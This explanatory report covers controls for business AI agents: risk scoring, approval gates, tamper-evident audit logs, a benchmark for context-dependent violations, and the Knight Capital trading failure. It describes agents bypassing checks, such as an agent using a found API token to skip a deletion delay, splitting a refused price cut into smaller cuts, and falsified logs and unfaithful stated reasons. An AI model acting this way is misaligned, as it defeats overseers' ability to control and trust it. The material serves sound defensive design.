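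The fourth layer calculates a risk level of 0 (low), 1 (medium), 2 (high) or 3 (critical). Every tool starts with a base level, which the software adjusts for each request.

| Condition | Change in risk level |
|---|---|
| More than 10 records affected | +1 |
| Another brand's records | +1 |
| Overwrites published content | +1 |
| Batch of more than 5 items | +1 |
| No way to undo the action | +1 |
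| Exactly one record | −1 |
| Only the agent's own store | −1 |

**final risk = base risk + sum of the changes, kept between 0 and 3**

An action needs approval if its final risk is 2 or more. The price cut on the hose affects one product in the agent's own store, which lowers its risk by two levels. If the price tool's base risk is high, the final risk is 2 − 2 = 0, and the agent can cut the price without approval. If the base risk is critical, the final risk is medium, which also needs no approval. If the displayed price counts as published content, the risk rises by one level, and the cut would then need approval with a critical tool but not with a high-risk one.

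A 3 per cent cut and a 90 per cent cut would get the same result, because the size of the change is not among the factors. A separate hard limit would work better than marking the tool as always needing approval, which would delay even a 1 per cent cut. For example, any cut above 15 per cent could go to the regional manager. The request would then stop at the fifth layer, the approval gate.

The sixth layer carries out the action either completely or not at all. If the connection drops after a 30 per cent price cut and the agent tries again, a second cut would take the price from $28 to $19.60, well below what the hose cost. To prevent this, if the agent repeats a request within 24 hours (the default period), the software returns the earlier result instead of acting again. For 13 of the 85 tools, it also rereads the record after the action and compares it with what the agent intended.

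Pan and Hou tested their interface against a conventional one on 50 tasks, using the same language model, MiniMax-M2.7, with both. The agent completed 44 tasks with the new interface and 32 with the conventional one. The main reason seems to be that the new tools accept descriptions such as "downtown branch" and look up the record themselves, so errors from invented record numbers fell from 14 tasks to 2. People had to step in on 3 tasks instead of 11, but the average response took 4.6 seconds instead of 3.1.

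These results measure how well agents complete tasks and are weak evidence of how well the layers stop bad actions. Pan and Hou report that in four weeks of real use, the software unnecessarily escalated 23 of the 1,247 calls that would have changed something, or 1.84 per cent. They also report an average escalation rate of 18.3 per cent. If that rate applies to these calls, the software escalated about 228 of them, and about one escalation in ten was unnecessary. They do not report how many harmful calls went through without approval, which matters more. All the figures come from a single system.

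The layers also check only actions that pass through them. The PocketOS agent never encountered the dashboard's 48-hour delay because it had found a token for the API. A pricing agent that finds a password for the price database could bypass all six layers in the same way, so a company has to keep such credentials out of the agent's reach. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) adds a rule for agents that pass tasks to other agents. The second agent should get only permissions that both the first agent and the person who made the original request hold, and software outside the model should determine those permissions.

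### What an approval gate has to do

Ordinary permission checks return yes or no. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026), a design from the software vendor SuperAgentX AI, adds a third answer, "approve", which suspends the action until a person decides. For this to work, approval has to come before the action's first effect. Suppose the Riverside sale involves emailing customers, printing shelf labels and changing the price. If only the price change requires approval, the regional manager gets the request after customers have read about the sale, and rejecting it means breaking a promise to them. Song recommends automated tests to check that the software stops before any side effect and behaves correctly after both an approval and a rejection.

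The software also has to save exactly what it proposed. Pan and Hou's system saves the tool, its parameters, the records involved and the risk assessment, and later resumes the action from this copy. For the hose sale, the copy should contain the $28 price, not just "30 per cent off". If somebody lowers the hose's regular price to $36 on Saturday, 30 per cent off becomes $25.20, which nobody approved. The approver's screen has to show the same details. Song requires an approval button to apply only to the item and scope shown on the screen, so a click on "approve hose sale" at Riverside can't start the sale at every store.

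After a rejection, Pan and Hou's software returns the approver's reason to the agent. This is useful if the reason is "wrong store", but it also lets the agent look for another way to do what was refused. Song's rule is that an agent may not get around a refusal by using another tool or another agent. This can be hard to enforce, because three successive cuts of 10 per cent would bring the hose down to $29.16 while each stayed below the 15 per cent limit. In Pan and Hou's design, the agent can do other work while it waits, so it might propose these cuts before the regional manager has answered.

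Some approval requests never get an answer. Pan and Hou's software gives the agent an estimated waiting time, but they describe no rule for what happens when that time runs out. Song requires a time limit and a defined failure path for tasks that one agent hands to another, and approval requests need both too. Silence should usually count as a rejection, because an unchanged price rarely does much harm. But waiting does cause harm when the action is a stock order with a five o'clock supplier deadline or a correction of a wrong price, so such requests should go to a deputy while there is still time to act. The Riverside request should also expire when the planned sale ends, so that an approval on Monday morning can't start a weekend sale.

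Permissions can also lapse during the wait. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for evaluating business agents, treats authority as something a person or agent holds at a particular time. If the Riverside manager leaves the company on Saturday, the manager's agent should not change prices on Monday, even though its request passed the role check on Friday. Pan and Hou's software resumes where it stopped, after the permission checks, and they do not mention repeating those checks. A company that copies the design should add that step. The other data behind any delayed action should be current too. If the supplier has raised the hose's cost to $30 during the wait, the approved price of $28 should go back to the approver.

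### Different thresholds for actions that cannot be undone

Abdelwahab sums up Railway's design principle as making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast. Under the earlier rule for when a review pays, and with the same invented figures, an action that could lose $5,000 needs review if its chance of error is above 0.9 per cent. If the company can undo the action and keep the loss to $300, the threshold rises to $28 / $200, or 14 per cent. Software with a 5 per cent error rate should therefore wait for a person when the possible loss is $5,000, but act alone when it is $300.

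The $300 loss assumes that somebody notices the mistake within a day. Suppose the agent applies the hose price cut to the whole chain by mistake, and the shops sell a total of 25 hoses a day for $12 less than they should. If an employee restores the price after one day, the company loses $300. After six days it has lost $1,800, and the threshold falls to about 2.5 per cent. A company that wants fewer approvals therefore needs faster monitoring, and it should set its thresholds by how long it actually takes to find mistakes.

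Whether an action is reversible can also depend on how somebody carries it out. At Railway, the same deletion was reversible from the dashboard but officially permanent through the API. Railway's fix was to delay the deletion. A delay is often better than an undo function because the action has not yet taken effect. Companies can delay many business actions without much disruption. A purchasing system could hold the day's orders until just before the supplier's evening deadline, and a sales system could hold an email for ten minutes. The delay helps little if nobody checks for mistakes during it. In the Railway case, Crane noticed the loss quickly and says he contacted Railway within ten minutes.

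Pan and Hou's formula adds one risk level when an action can't be undone, but other factors can cancel the increase. Under this formula, the PocketOS deletion would gain one level because it is irreversible, lose one because it affects a single volume, and lose another because the volume belongs to the agent's own customer. A deletion tool with a high base risk would then fall to medium and run without approval, unless the company had separately marked it as always needing approval. A sales formula that lets a large deal outweigh a customer's request for no contact has the same weakness. It would be safer if irreversibility set a minimum risk level that no other factor could lower.

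### Why the proposer should not be the approver

After the deletion, Crane called for confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself. Many websites make users type "DELETE" before erasing something. This makes a person pause, but a program can send that word as easily as any other text. A message to the owner's phone would be an effective check if the agent had no access to the phone.

Song goes further by having the model propose an action and control software outside the model authorise it and carry it out. This separation matters because an approver helps only by catching errors the proposer has missed. If both rely on the same wrong stock count, the approver will approve the mistake. If half of all errors come from data the approver also relies on, the share of errors caught falls from 60 to 30 per cent. With the invented figures and an error rate of 2 per cent, a wrong action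 then has to lose $4,600 instead of $2,300 before a review pays for itself.

People can also end up approving their own ideas. If the Riverside manager told the agent to clear out the hoses and then approves the cut, the approval adds little. Sure suggests that some actions need two approvers and that companies should never delegate certain others to an agent. For a 5 per cent cut in one store, a second approver would probably cost more than the mistakes. Companies can decide whether to add a second reviewer with the same rule they use for the first, taking p as the chance that an error remains after the first review.

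### Harmless alone, forbidden in context

The three successive price cuts show a gap in checks that look at one action at a time. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) tests for this gap. Each case records an agent's work up to a final action that the agent has proposed but not yet carried out. Each risky case is paired with a harmless one that ends in the same action. In one pair, an agent prepares a spring-sale update for a product page and then proposes to publish it. The required approval is on file in the harmless version but missing in the risky one. A checker that always blocks publishing, or always allows it, would get one of the two cases wrong.

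The main set has 100 such pairs, divided equally among four kinds of problem:

- Information that is harmless in pieces becomes sensitive when the agent combines it, such as customers' names and their purchases in a form for an outside partner.
- The destination is wrong, such as an order notice addressed to someone other than the customer.
- A required approval is missing.
- The agent has drifted from its task. It should change only the text of a shop's banner, for example, but is about to save a different setting.

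There are also 24 control cases in which the final action reveals the violation, 30 short cases with obvious risks, and 40 more pairs from online marketing.

Cong and colleagues tested five language models on each case in two ways. In the first, the model received only the company's policies and the final action, with all its details. In the second, it also received the user's request, the earlier steps and current records such as approvals, and had to work out the relevant facts before judging the action.

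| Model | Violations found from the action alone | Violations found with the earlier steps and records | Harmless twins allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9% | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 93% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9% | 88% | 92% |

GPT-4o-mini, the main model in the study, found all 24 violations in the control cases, with or without the additional information. It found only 9 per cent of violations in the other cases when it saw the action alone, partly because Cong and colleagues kept only cases in which no single step reveals the problem. The 9 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how many violations a company's existing checks would catch. More interestingly, the models could find nearly all of these violations once they had the missing information.

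Giving a checker the history isn't enough by itself. Cong and colleagues also tested several existing safeguards on 100 risky actions. Keyword filters and rules for single steps stopped none of them. A rule-based checker that could read all the earlier steps, but did not work out facts such as "this draft contains internal prices", let 92 per cent through. The best safeguard, GuardAgent, let 39 per cent through. Cong and colleagues scored these results with their own language-model checker, although its judgements agreed well with those of two human annotators.

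False alarms would be a problem in practice. If 10 of every 1,000 actions broke a policy, a checker with GPT-4o-mini's rates would flag nearly all 10, but also about 59 of the 990 harmless ones, so only one flag in seven would be right. At Claude Sonnet 4.6's rates, there would be 178 false alarms. But the harmless twins are deliberately difficult, so ordinary work should cause fewer false alarms.

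A second experiment supports this. Cong and colleagues applied the checker to records of four weeks of work by a real marketing agent at an online retailer, where it wrongly flagged 2.5 per cent of harmless actions. The agent's "residual risk", the share of risky runs that still ended in a forbidden action, was 61 per cent. The usual measures made it look safe, since it completed 92 per cent of its tasks and only 8 per cent of outcomes broke a policy. Those measures miss, for example, an email draft that contains internal prices but has not been sent. The checker ran only on past records and never blocked the live agent. It took a median of 0.43 seconds and cost $0.0028 per action, which is cheap enough to use on everything that leaves the company.

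### Rules, history and judgement

Software can find some violations in LatentRiskBench without a language model. The second way of testing added both the earlier steps and current records, and Cong and colleagues do not report how much each contributed. If the approval for the spring-sale update is a field in the product database, a fixed rule can check it before publishing. Another rule can compare the address on an order notice with the address on the order. Fixed rules can catch any error that someone has anticipated and that appears in a field the software can read.

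Missing data are a common source of error. Song tested a program that had to share out 600 kilowatts of demand between two data centres. One had 400 kilowatts free, and the record for the other was missing. Such code usually treats a missing number as zero, so the program reported a shortage of 200 kilowatts that might not exist. A version with an explicit rule for missing data reported insufficient evidence and named the site with no record. In the hose example, reading a missing stock count as zero would lead to an order for 380 hoses instead of 200, still under the $10,000 cap. A rule requiring a valid count before any order would stop it.

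Other errors show up only in comparison with earlier actions or data, such as the three 10 per cent cuts or a stock count that drops from 180 to 18 overnight. A fixed rule, such as a limit on the total price cut over 30 days, can catch these errors too once somebody has anticipated them. Language models are more useful for cases that are hard to write down in advance, such as an agent that drifts from what the user asked for.

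The original price cut at Riverside could pass all of these checks. The agent has permission, $28 is above cost, the regional manager's approval is on file, and nothing in the history is suspicious. But the store earns $15 on a hose at $40 and only $3 at $28, so it has to sell five times as many to earn the same. If it normally sells 20 a week and has 60 in stock, it cannot sell the 100 it needs. The store also makes little profit on hoses that would have sold at full price in May.

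The chain could add a rule for this case too, but the next bad proposal will have different numbers. A general rule such as "no price cut that lowers expected profit" needs a forecast of how many more hoses people will buy at $28, and the agent may have proposed the cut because of that forecast. If the forecast is wrong, the rule will allow the same mistake. An approval gate helps here only if the approver has information about hoses that the software lacks.

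## Records that let an automated action be traced

Some wrong actions get past every check, and the company then has to find out what happened. Suppose the hardware chain's pricing software cuts the price of the garden hose from $40 to $19 in every store overnight, although the chain pays $25 for it. A store manager notices at 10:30 on Tuesday morning, and head office restores the old price. The stores have sold only nine hoses by then, but nobody knows why the price changed or how many other products have the same problem.

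### One price change, field by field

The chain's audit record stores what the software proposed, which data and rules it used, who approved the action and what happened afterwards. The entry for the hose might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Entry 88,214, request 3071, Tuesday 02:14 | Which request does this belong to? |
| Data snapshot | Price $40, unit cost $2.50 (supplier's file, Monday 22:00), competitor's price $19 | Which data did the software use? |
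| Versions | Pricing model 7.2, price rules 31 | Can somebody repeat the calculation? |
| Recommendation | Cut the hose to $19 in all stores at 03:00 | What did the software propose? |
| Checks | Price above cost: passed. Cut of 15% or less: failed, so approval needed | Which rules applied, with what result? |
| Approver | Pricing manager, Monday 17:40: match competitors on garden products until Sunday, never below cost | Who allowed this, and what exactly did they allow? |
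| Write-back | Price database accepted $19 at 03:00 | Did the action take effect? |
| Outcome | 9 hoses sold at $19, price restored at 10:32 | What happened, and did anyone undo it? |

The write-back field confirms that the $19 price came from the software and not from an employee's typing error. The check against selling below cost passed even though the hose cost the chain $25. The data snapshot shows that the supplier's file had a misplaced decimal point, so the software compared $19 with a cost of $2.50. The chain can now search the log for every other price that used Monday's file, which is probably more useful than anything it learns about the hose.

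This works only if the entry stores the values themselves. If it stored a link to the cost field, and a clerk corrected the cost at nine o'clock, an investigator at eleven would find a cost of $25 next to a passed check, with no explanation. The entry also needs the version numbers, because rules changed on Tuesday may give a different result from the rules that ran on Monday night.

Published designs for such records contain similar fields. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) records the policy clauses that produced each decision and identifiers that link the entry to the original request. *Adaptive Workflow Intelligence* (Viswambaran, 2026) also stores the actions that the rules permitted at that moment. An investigator could then see whether the software chose $19 over a permitted $38 or had no other option.

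### What a record must make recoverable

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, divide what an auditor needs into five dimensions:

- **Action recoverability:** the log contains every relevant action in enough detail to reconstruct it. "Price tool called" is not enough without the product and the new price.
- **Lifecycle coverage:** the log includes refusals, retries, approvals and hand-offs as well as completed actions.
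- **Policy checkability:** an auditor can work out from the log whether an action followed a given rule.
- **Responsibility attribution:** the log connects the action to everyone who caused or authorised it.
- **Evidence integrity:** nobody can change the log unnoticed.

Lifecycle coverage matters when an agent is refused a 30 per cent price cut and makes three 10 per cent cuts instead. A log of only completed actions would show three small cuts that broke no rule, but not the refusal. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) therefore requires a record of rejected approvals and policy exceptions.

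Companies can easily lose the ability to check actions against a policy by accident. Checking a log against a rule can show that an action complied, show that it broke the rule, or leave the question undecidable. Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is undecidable if a field it needs is missing from all the relevant entries, however many entries there are. For example, a company that did not log unit costs could not use its log to check whether it had broken a rule against selling below cost, even with ten million entries.

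A company can work on these dimensions at three stages. Before deployment, it can *detect* gaps, such as a pricing tool that writes no log, by scanning code and settings, although a scan cannot show how the software will behave later. During operation, it can *enforce* rules with software that intercepts, checks and records each action. Afterwards, it can *recover* what happened from the remaining evidence, but not fields that were never stored. Enforcement contributes the most because only it can observe a live action and create protected evidence of it at the same time.

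Nian and colleagues support each of the three with tests of their own tools. The scan found 617 security problems in six open-source agent projects, which is only indirect evidence about their logs. The enforcement tool, Aegis, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action, and less than 23.1 milliseconds for 99 per cent of actions. That is negligible next to the 1 to 30 seconds a language model typically takes to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless actions.

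The recovery tool hides statistical signals in the text each agent writes, so an auditor can later tell which agent wrote which passage. It correctly attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the words and word parts. This could help with a disputed report, but a price such as $19 is too short to carry a hidden signal. The researchers have not yet carried out a complete audit of a single system.

### Why the chain of authorisation is harder to record

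Aegis recorded which program made each call, but only part of the chain of people and programs behind it. A program has to log in before it can change a price, so its request identifies it. The request also identifies the people and programs behind it only if each one passes that information on.

Suppose the pricing manager asks a planning agent to match competitors' prices. The planning agent hands the task to a pricing agent, which logs in to the price database as "pricing-service". The database records that name for every price that changes that night. If the planning agent did not pass on the manager's identity, the changes can be traced only to "pricing-service". Tracing is also harder if the programs come from different vendors with different log formats, or if permissions change while the task is running.

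Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose a way to trace automated actions in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft for the body that sets internet standards. They point out that ordinary logs contain events such as "payment executed" without connecting them to an approval. In their proposal, each participant writes its own records, and a shared trace identifier connects them. An action record names the program that acted, the person it acted for and the earlier event that led to the action. A delegation record shows who passed which permission to whom, and when it expires. Other records store each change in permissions and what triggered it, such as a user's approval. Together, these records let an auditor work out which permissions were in force at a given time.

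Even a perfect chain of authorisation would not include the supplier who misplaced the decimal point, because the supplier authorised nothing. The investigator finds the supplier through the data snapshot.

It also matters which system recorded the approval. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's own log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no matching permission. The email therefore broke the firm's policy, regardless of what the person at the keyboard intended. Even a genuine permission doesn't show what the approver understood. The pricing manager, for example, approved a plan to match competitors but never saw the figure of $19.

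### Hash chains and what they miss

After an expensive mistake, somebody may be tempted to edit the log. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if even one character changes. Each entry's hash covers its own contents and the hash of the entry before:

**hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, contents of entry n)**

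If somebody changes the price in entry 88,214 from $19 to $39, that entry's hash no longer matches the one that went into entry 88,215. To hide the edit, they would have to recalculate every later hash. Anyone who controls the whole log can do this, so the company should regularly give the latest hash to an outside party such as its auditor. The company can also sign entries digitally, which Nian and colleagues rank as the strongest of four levels of protection, above hash chains, logs that only allow additions, and no protection.

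A hash chain does not show whether its newest entries are missing. If a log of 90,000 entries loses the last 50, the remaining 89,950 still form a valid chain. The outside party's copy of the latest hash would reveal the loss, but only for entries written before that party received the copy.

A hash chain also cannot show that an entry was true when it was written. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made an AI coding agent's software write false records. In 14 runs the software left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the software that runs the agent writes the record.

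Comparing two logs reveals altered records more reliably than reading one log carefully. When Dai and colleagues made one alteration in each of a set of records, the model with the fewest false alarms noticed 49 per cent of the alterations and wrongly suspected 5 per cent of the untouched records. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, noticed 37 per cent and wrongly suspected 10 per cent. Software outside the agent's control also kept a second log of the traffic between the agent and its model. Comparing the two logs revealed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 clean records.

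Price databases often keep their own list of changes, so a retailer may already have a second log that it can compare with the agent's log every night. A price change without a matching agent entry may mean that the agent bypassed its log or that an employee changed the price by hand. An agent entry without a matching price change may mean that the write-back failed.

The comparison also determines what the chain can claim publicly. By Zhao's reasoning, a single unapproved cut disproves the statement "a manager approves every price cut above 15 per cent". To confirm the statement, the chain needs a complete list of cuts from a source other than the agent. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Zhao notes that the Act does not specify which records would prove or disprove a given claim. Ordinary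 retail pricing is probably not high-risk under the Act.

### Refusing to act without a record

Logs also lose entries by accident, for example when a database crashes. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a design meant to prevent this. A service called the policy decision point evaluates each action an agent proposes and returns "allow", "deny" or "require approval". It saves an audit record of each decision in a hash chain before returning the decision. If it cannot save the record, it returns an error saying it is unavailable. The agent's software must then either refuse the action (fail closed) or carry it out and note in a local file that it ran unchecked (fail open).

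Shaw calls the log complete if it has five properties:

- Every decision that the agent's software received has exactly one record, with the same answer.
- No request has two decision records.
- Every decision record belongs to a request that somebody actually sent.
- The hash chain verifies.
- An action set to fail closed runs only after a recorded "allow", and an action set to fail open leaves either a decision record or a note that it ran unchecked.

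To test the first four properties, a program sent about 30 requests a second for 75 seconds and kept its own list of the answers. In most runs, Shaw caused a fault after 20 seconds and repaired it after 40. The 13 kinds of fault included killing or freezing the database, cutting or slowing the network, filling the storage and killing the decision service. Afterwards, a checking program compared the list with the hash chain. Shaw did five runs for each kind of fault and five without a fault, for a total of 70 runs and 155,946 requests.

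No decisions were missing from the chain. Shaw then set the database to report records as saved before they had reached the disk, and killed it in five more runs. Seven decisions were missing, at least one in each run. All five hash chains still verified because the lost entries were the newest. With the normal setting, the same crash lost nothing in five runs.

This is good evidence that the disk setting and the order of saving and answering both matter. But Shaw built both the system and the checking program, ran everything on one laptop and did not test a power cut. Shaw also did not measure how much systems lose when they answer first and save the record later, as many do.

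During the 70 runs, the decision point refused 29,166 requests, or 19 per cent, and left 1,668 unanswered. A real system would refuse far fewer, because its database would not usually be broken for 20 seconds out of every 75. Without a fault, the service answered every request, with a median delay of 32 milliseconds. After a fault ended, it typically recovered within about a second.

Saving the record took 12.9 of the 28.6 milliseconds that the server spent on an average decision under light load. Capacity may be the bigger problem, because each hash depends on the one before, so a company's records have to be saved one at a time. One company could get about 58 decisions a second with 99 per cent of the answers arriving in under half a second. At that rate, checking 100,000 price changes takes almost half an hour, which is acceptable for an overnight job. When Shaw delayed traffic to the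 database by 50 milliseconds in each direction, the rate fell to about one decision a second, at which the same job would take more than a day.

The unsafe disk setting raised the capacity of Shaw's system only from 58.5 to 59.6 decisions a second. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, found a much larger difference in a small prototype, which handled 27,193 requests a second without waiting for the disk and about 242 when it waited for each record. The prototype probably does little besides writing records, whereas Shaw's system spends most of its time on other work. A company should therefore measure its own system before it gives up safety for speed.

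Failing closed suits most price cuts, which can wait a few minutes. But if the log's database is down at half past ten on Tuesday, a system that always fails closed will refuse to put the hose back to $40. Corrections like this could fail open instead. Shaw tested both settings in 17,810 calls through the product's own client software, with three kinds of fault. No action set to fail closed ran without a recorded "allow", and every action set to fail open left a record or a note. The product fails open by default, so a company has to change the setting to get the stronger guarantee.

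The hash chain also contains decisions that nobody acted on. In the 70 runs, 4,548 answers took more than two seconds to arrive, by which time the product's client software would already have timed out. Another 287 decisions were recorded in the chain, but their answers never arrived. Because an "allow" in the log does not prove that a price changed, the hose entry has a separate write-back field.

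### A complete record of a bad decision

The hose entry is complete, and an auditor who checked it against the chain's written rules would find that the software followed them, even though the price was wrong. The chain can use the record to identify the missing rule, which could block any price based on a unit cost that has halved since the day before. It could test this rule on the data snapshots in its log to see how many good price changes would also have been stopped.

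Many systems also record a reason in the model's own words, such as "high stock and weak demand", but this is the least reliable part of the record. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small language models to choose among several candidates and say what was missing from the description of one they had rejected. About 32 per cent of the specific complaints were false, because the description did contain the information. Rastogi then added the supposedly missing fact and asked again. In one of three experiments, this changed the choice clearly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length did. In the other two, the difference could have been chance.

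Written reasons still contain some information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations helped other models predict its behavior, and that for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. An investigator can use a written reason as a lead and then test it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) tests explanations by changing one factor and checking whether the decision changes and whether the new explanation mentions that factor.

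For the hose, the investigator could load the data snapshot into the same version of the model and raise the competitor's price from $19 to $38. If the recommendation changes but the model's explanation still mentions only stock and demand, the explanation has left out a cause. The investigator should repeat the test several times, because the same model can answer the same question differently, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. The investigator should be just as cautious about the step-by-step reasoning that some models write before they answer, because *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that these steps are not necessarily what led to the conclusion.

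The log recorded the misplaced decimal point at 02:14, more than eight hours before a store manager noticed the price. With thousands of new entries a night, nobody will find such an error by reading the log. The chain needs software that searches new entries for warning signs, such as a cost that fell by 90 per cent, and alerts a person who is awake and has the authority to stop the change. That person then has to act on the alert. Staff at the trading firm Knight Capital failed to do so in 2012, when automated emails pointed to a fault before the market opened.

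## Knight Capital and the laws that require checks before automated orders

At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August 2012, a computer system at Knight Capital, a US stockbroking firm, began sending employees automatic emails about an error called "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the stock market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them. In about 45 minutes of trading, Knight's software sent millions of orders that no customer wanted, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

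These figures come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. The software followed fixed instructions and contained no AI.

### One server out of eight

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router, a program called SMARS, received customers' orders and split them into smaller ones for the exchanges. An old function of the router, Power Peg, counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the code that counted shares to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

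In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag (a yes/no setting attached to an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old code, so that "yes" would start the new code instead. Staff installed the update on a few servers at a time from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work.

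On 1 August, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders after customers had all the shares they wanted. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router.

The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion more in shares than it owned and would have to buy them back.

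Knight's staff made the problem worse while trying to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, so flagged orders arriving there started Power Peg too. Rolling back is often sensible, but here the previous version contained the fault. Disconnecting the router first would have been safer, but Knight had no procedure for when to do so.

Knight's trades also harmed other investors, who bought and sold at distorted prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made up more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10 per cent. Knight nearly went bankrupt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

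### What the market access rule requires

Knight already had a legal duty to prevent this kind of accident under Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which had applied to it since July 2011. The rule covers broker-dealers (firms that trade shares for customers or for themselves) that can send orders directly to an exchange. When the SEC adopted the rule in November 2010, it said that a price shock from a single computer or human error could spread rapidly across the financial markets. The rule also ended "naked" access, in which a broker let customers' orders reach an exchange without first checking them.

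Under the rule, a firm needs controls that can block an order before it leaves. They have to cover three kinds of order:

- orders that would take a customer, or the whole firm, above a credit or capital limit set in advance
- orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range, or because they duplicate other orders
- orders that would break a regulation, or that involve shares the firm or customer may not trade.

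The firm must also restrict its trading systems to authorised people and make sure that surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades.

The rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed", and each firm sets its own dollar limits. This makes the rule workable for firms of very different sizes, but it also means a firm can mistakenly believe it complies.

The broker-dealer must have direct and exclusive control of the checks. It may delegate a check to a customer only if the customer is also a registered broker-dealer and can carry it out more effectively. A hedge fund that trades through a broker therefore can't raise its own limit. Business software needs the same separation. If the team that runs the ordering software can also change its spending cap, the team will probably raise the cap whenever it blocks an order.

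At least once a year, the firm must review whether its controls work and document the review. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

The review and certification requirements did little to protect Knight. Its compliance staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC found the certificate defective because it did not state that the controls actually complied. Better wording would have made little difference, because the chief executive believed that the controls complied.

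Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data as trading began on a Monday and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed the system involved but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### Which checks would have stopped the orders, and when

Knight's unwanted purchases and sales totaled $6.65 billion after 45 minutes, an average of about $148 million a minute, or $2.5 million a second. The SEC gives no minute-by-minute figures, so the times below assume that the faulty trading began at the market open and continued at a constant rate. The $1 billion limit is hypothetical.

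| Check | When it could have acted | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A second technician checks the update | Before 1 August | The eighth server still had the old code |
| Monitoring includes the automatic emails | 8:01 | They named the fault 89 minutes before the open |
| Orders leaving the router are compared with those entering | 9:30, at the first surplus order | The customer's order was already complete |
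| The account's $2 million limit blocks new orders | 9:30, within about a second | Unwanted shares were piling up in this account |
| A firm-wide limit of $1 billion blocks new orders | About 9:37 | The unwanted position passes $1 billion |
| A written rule tells staff when to disconnect | Some minutes after 9:30 | Senior staff saw the positions growing at the open |
| The existing 9.5 per cent price limit | Never | It did not apply to these orders |
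| The existing monitoring screen | Never | It could not block orders |
| The yearly review and certification | Never | They do not act on individual orders |

Comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones would have been the best of these checks once trading had begun. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router has already bought 1,000, the next order is wrong at any share price. The check does not require a forecast or a judgement about how large a loss is acceptable. The market access rule required a control of this kind because it covers duplicate orders.

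A firm-wide capital limit is cruder. A firm that handles a tenth of US share trading needs a high limit, or the limit will block its normal business. With a limit of $1 billion, Knight would still have built up about 15 per cent of its unwanted position. If the loss had been in proportion, it would have been about $69 million, which is $390 million less than Knight actually lost.

Knight had already set the $2 million limit on the account that collected trades its systems could not match to a customer's order, which was the kind of trade the router was producing. But the limit was not linked to the software that sent orders. People had to watch the positions on a screen that did not show the limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Similarly, a $10,000 cap on hose orders would not stop a larger order if the purchasing software only displayed the cap.

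Knight also had a price limit, which blocked orders priced more than 9.5 per cent away from the best quote in the market when the customer's order arrived. The limit did not apply to orders received before the open for the opening auction, which included the 212 orders. Even if it had, it would have let through any number of orders at ordinary prices.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3 per cent of what it had already lost, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The case was the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

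### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

A retailer that automates its prices or purchases has no duty as specific as this. US law requires companies listed on a stock exchange to have accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's authorisation. But that authorisation can be general, so a policy that lets the software place orders may well be enough. Competition and price-disclosure laws also apply to automated prices, but they address collusion and what customers are told, not errors such as a misplaced decimal point.

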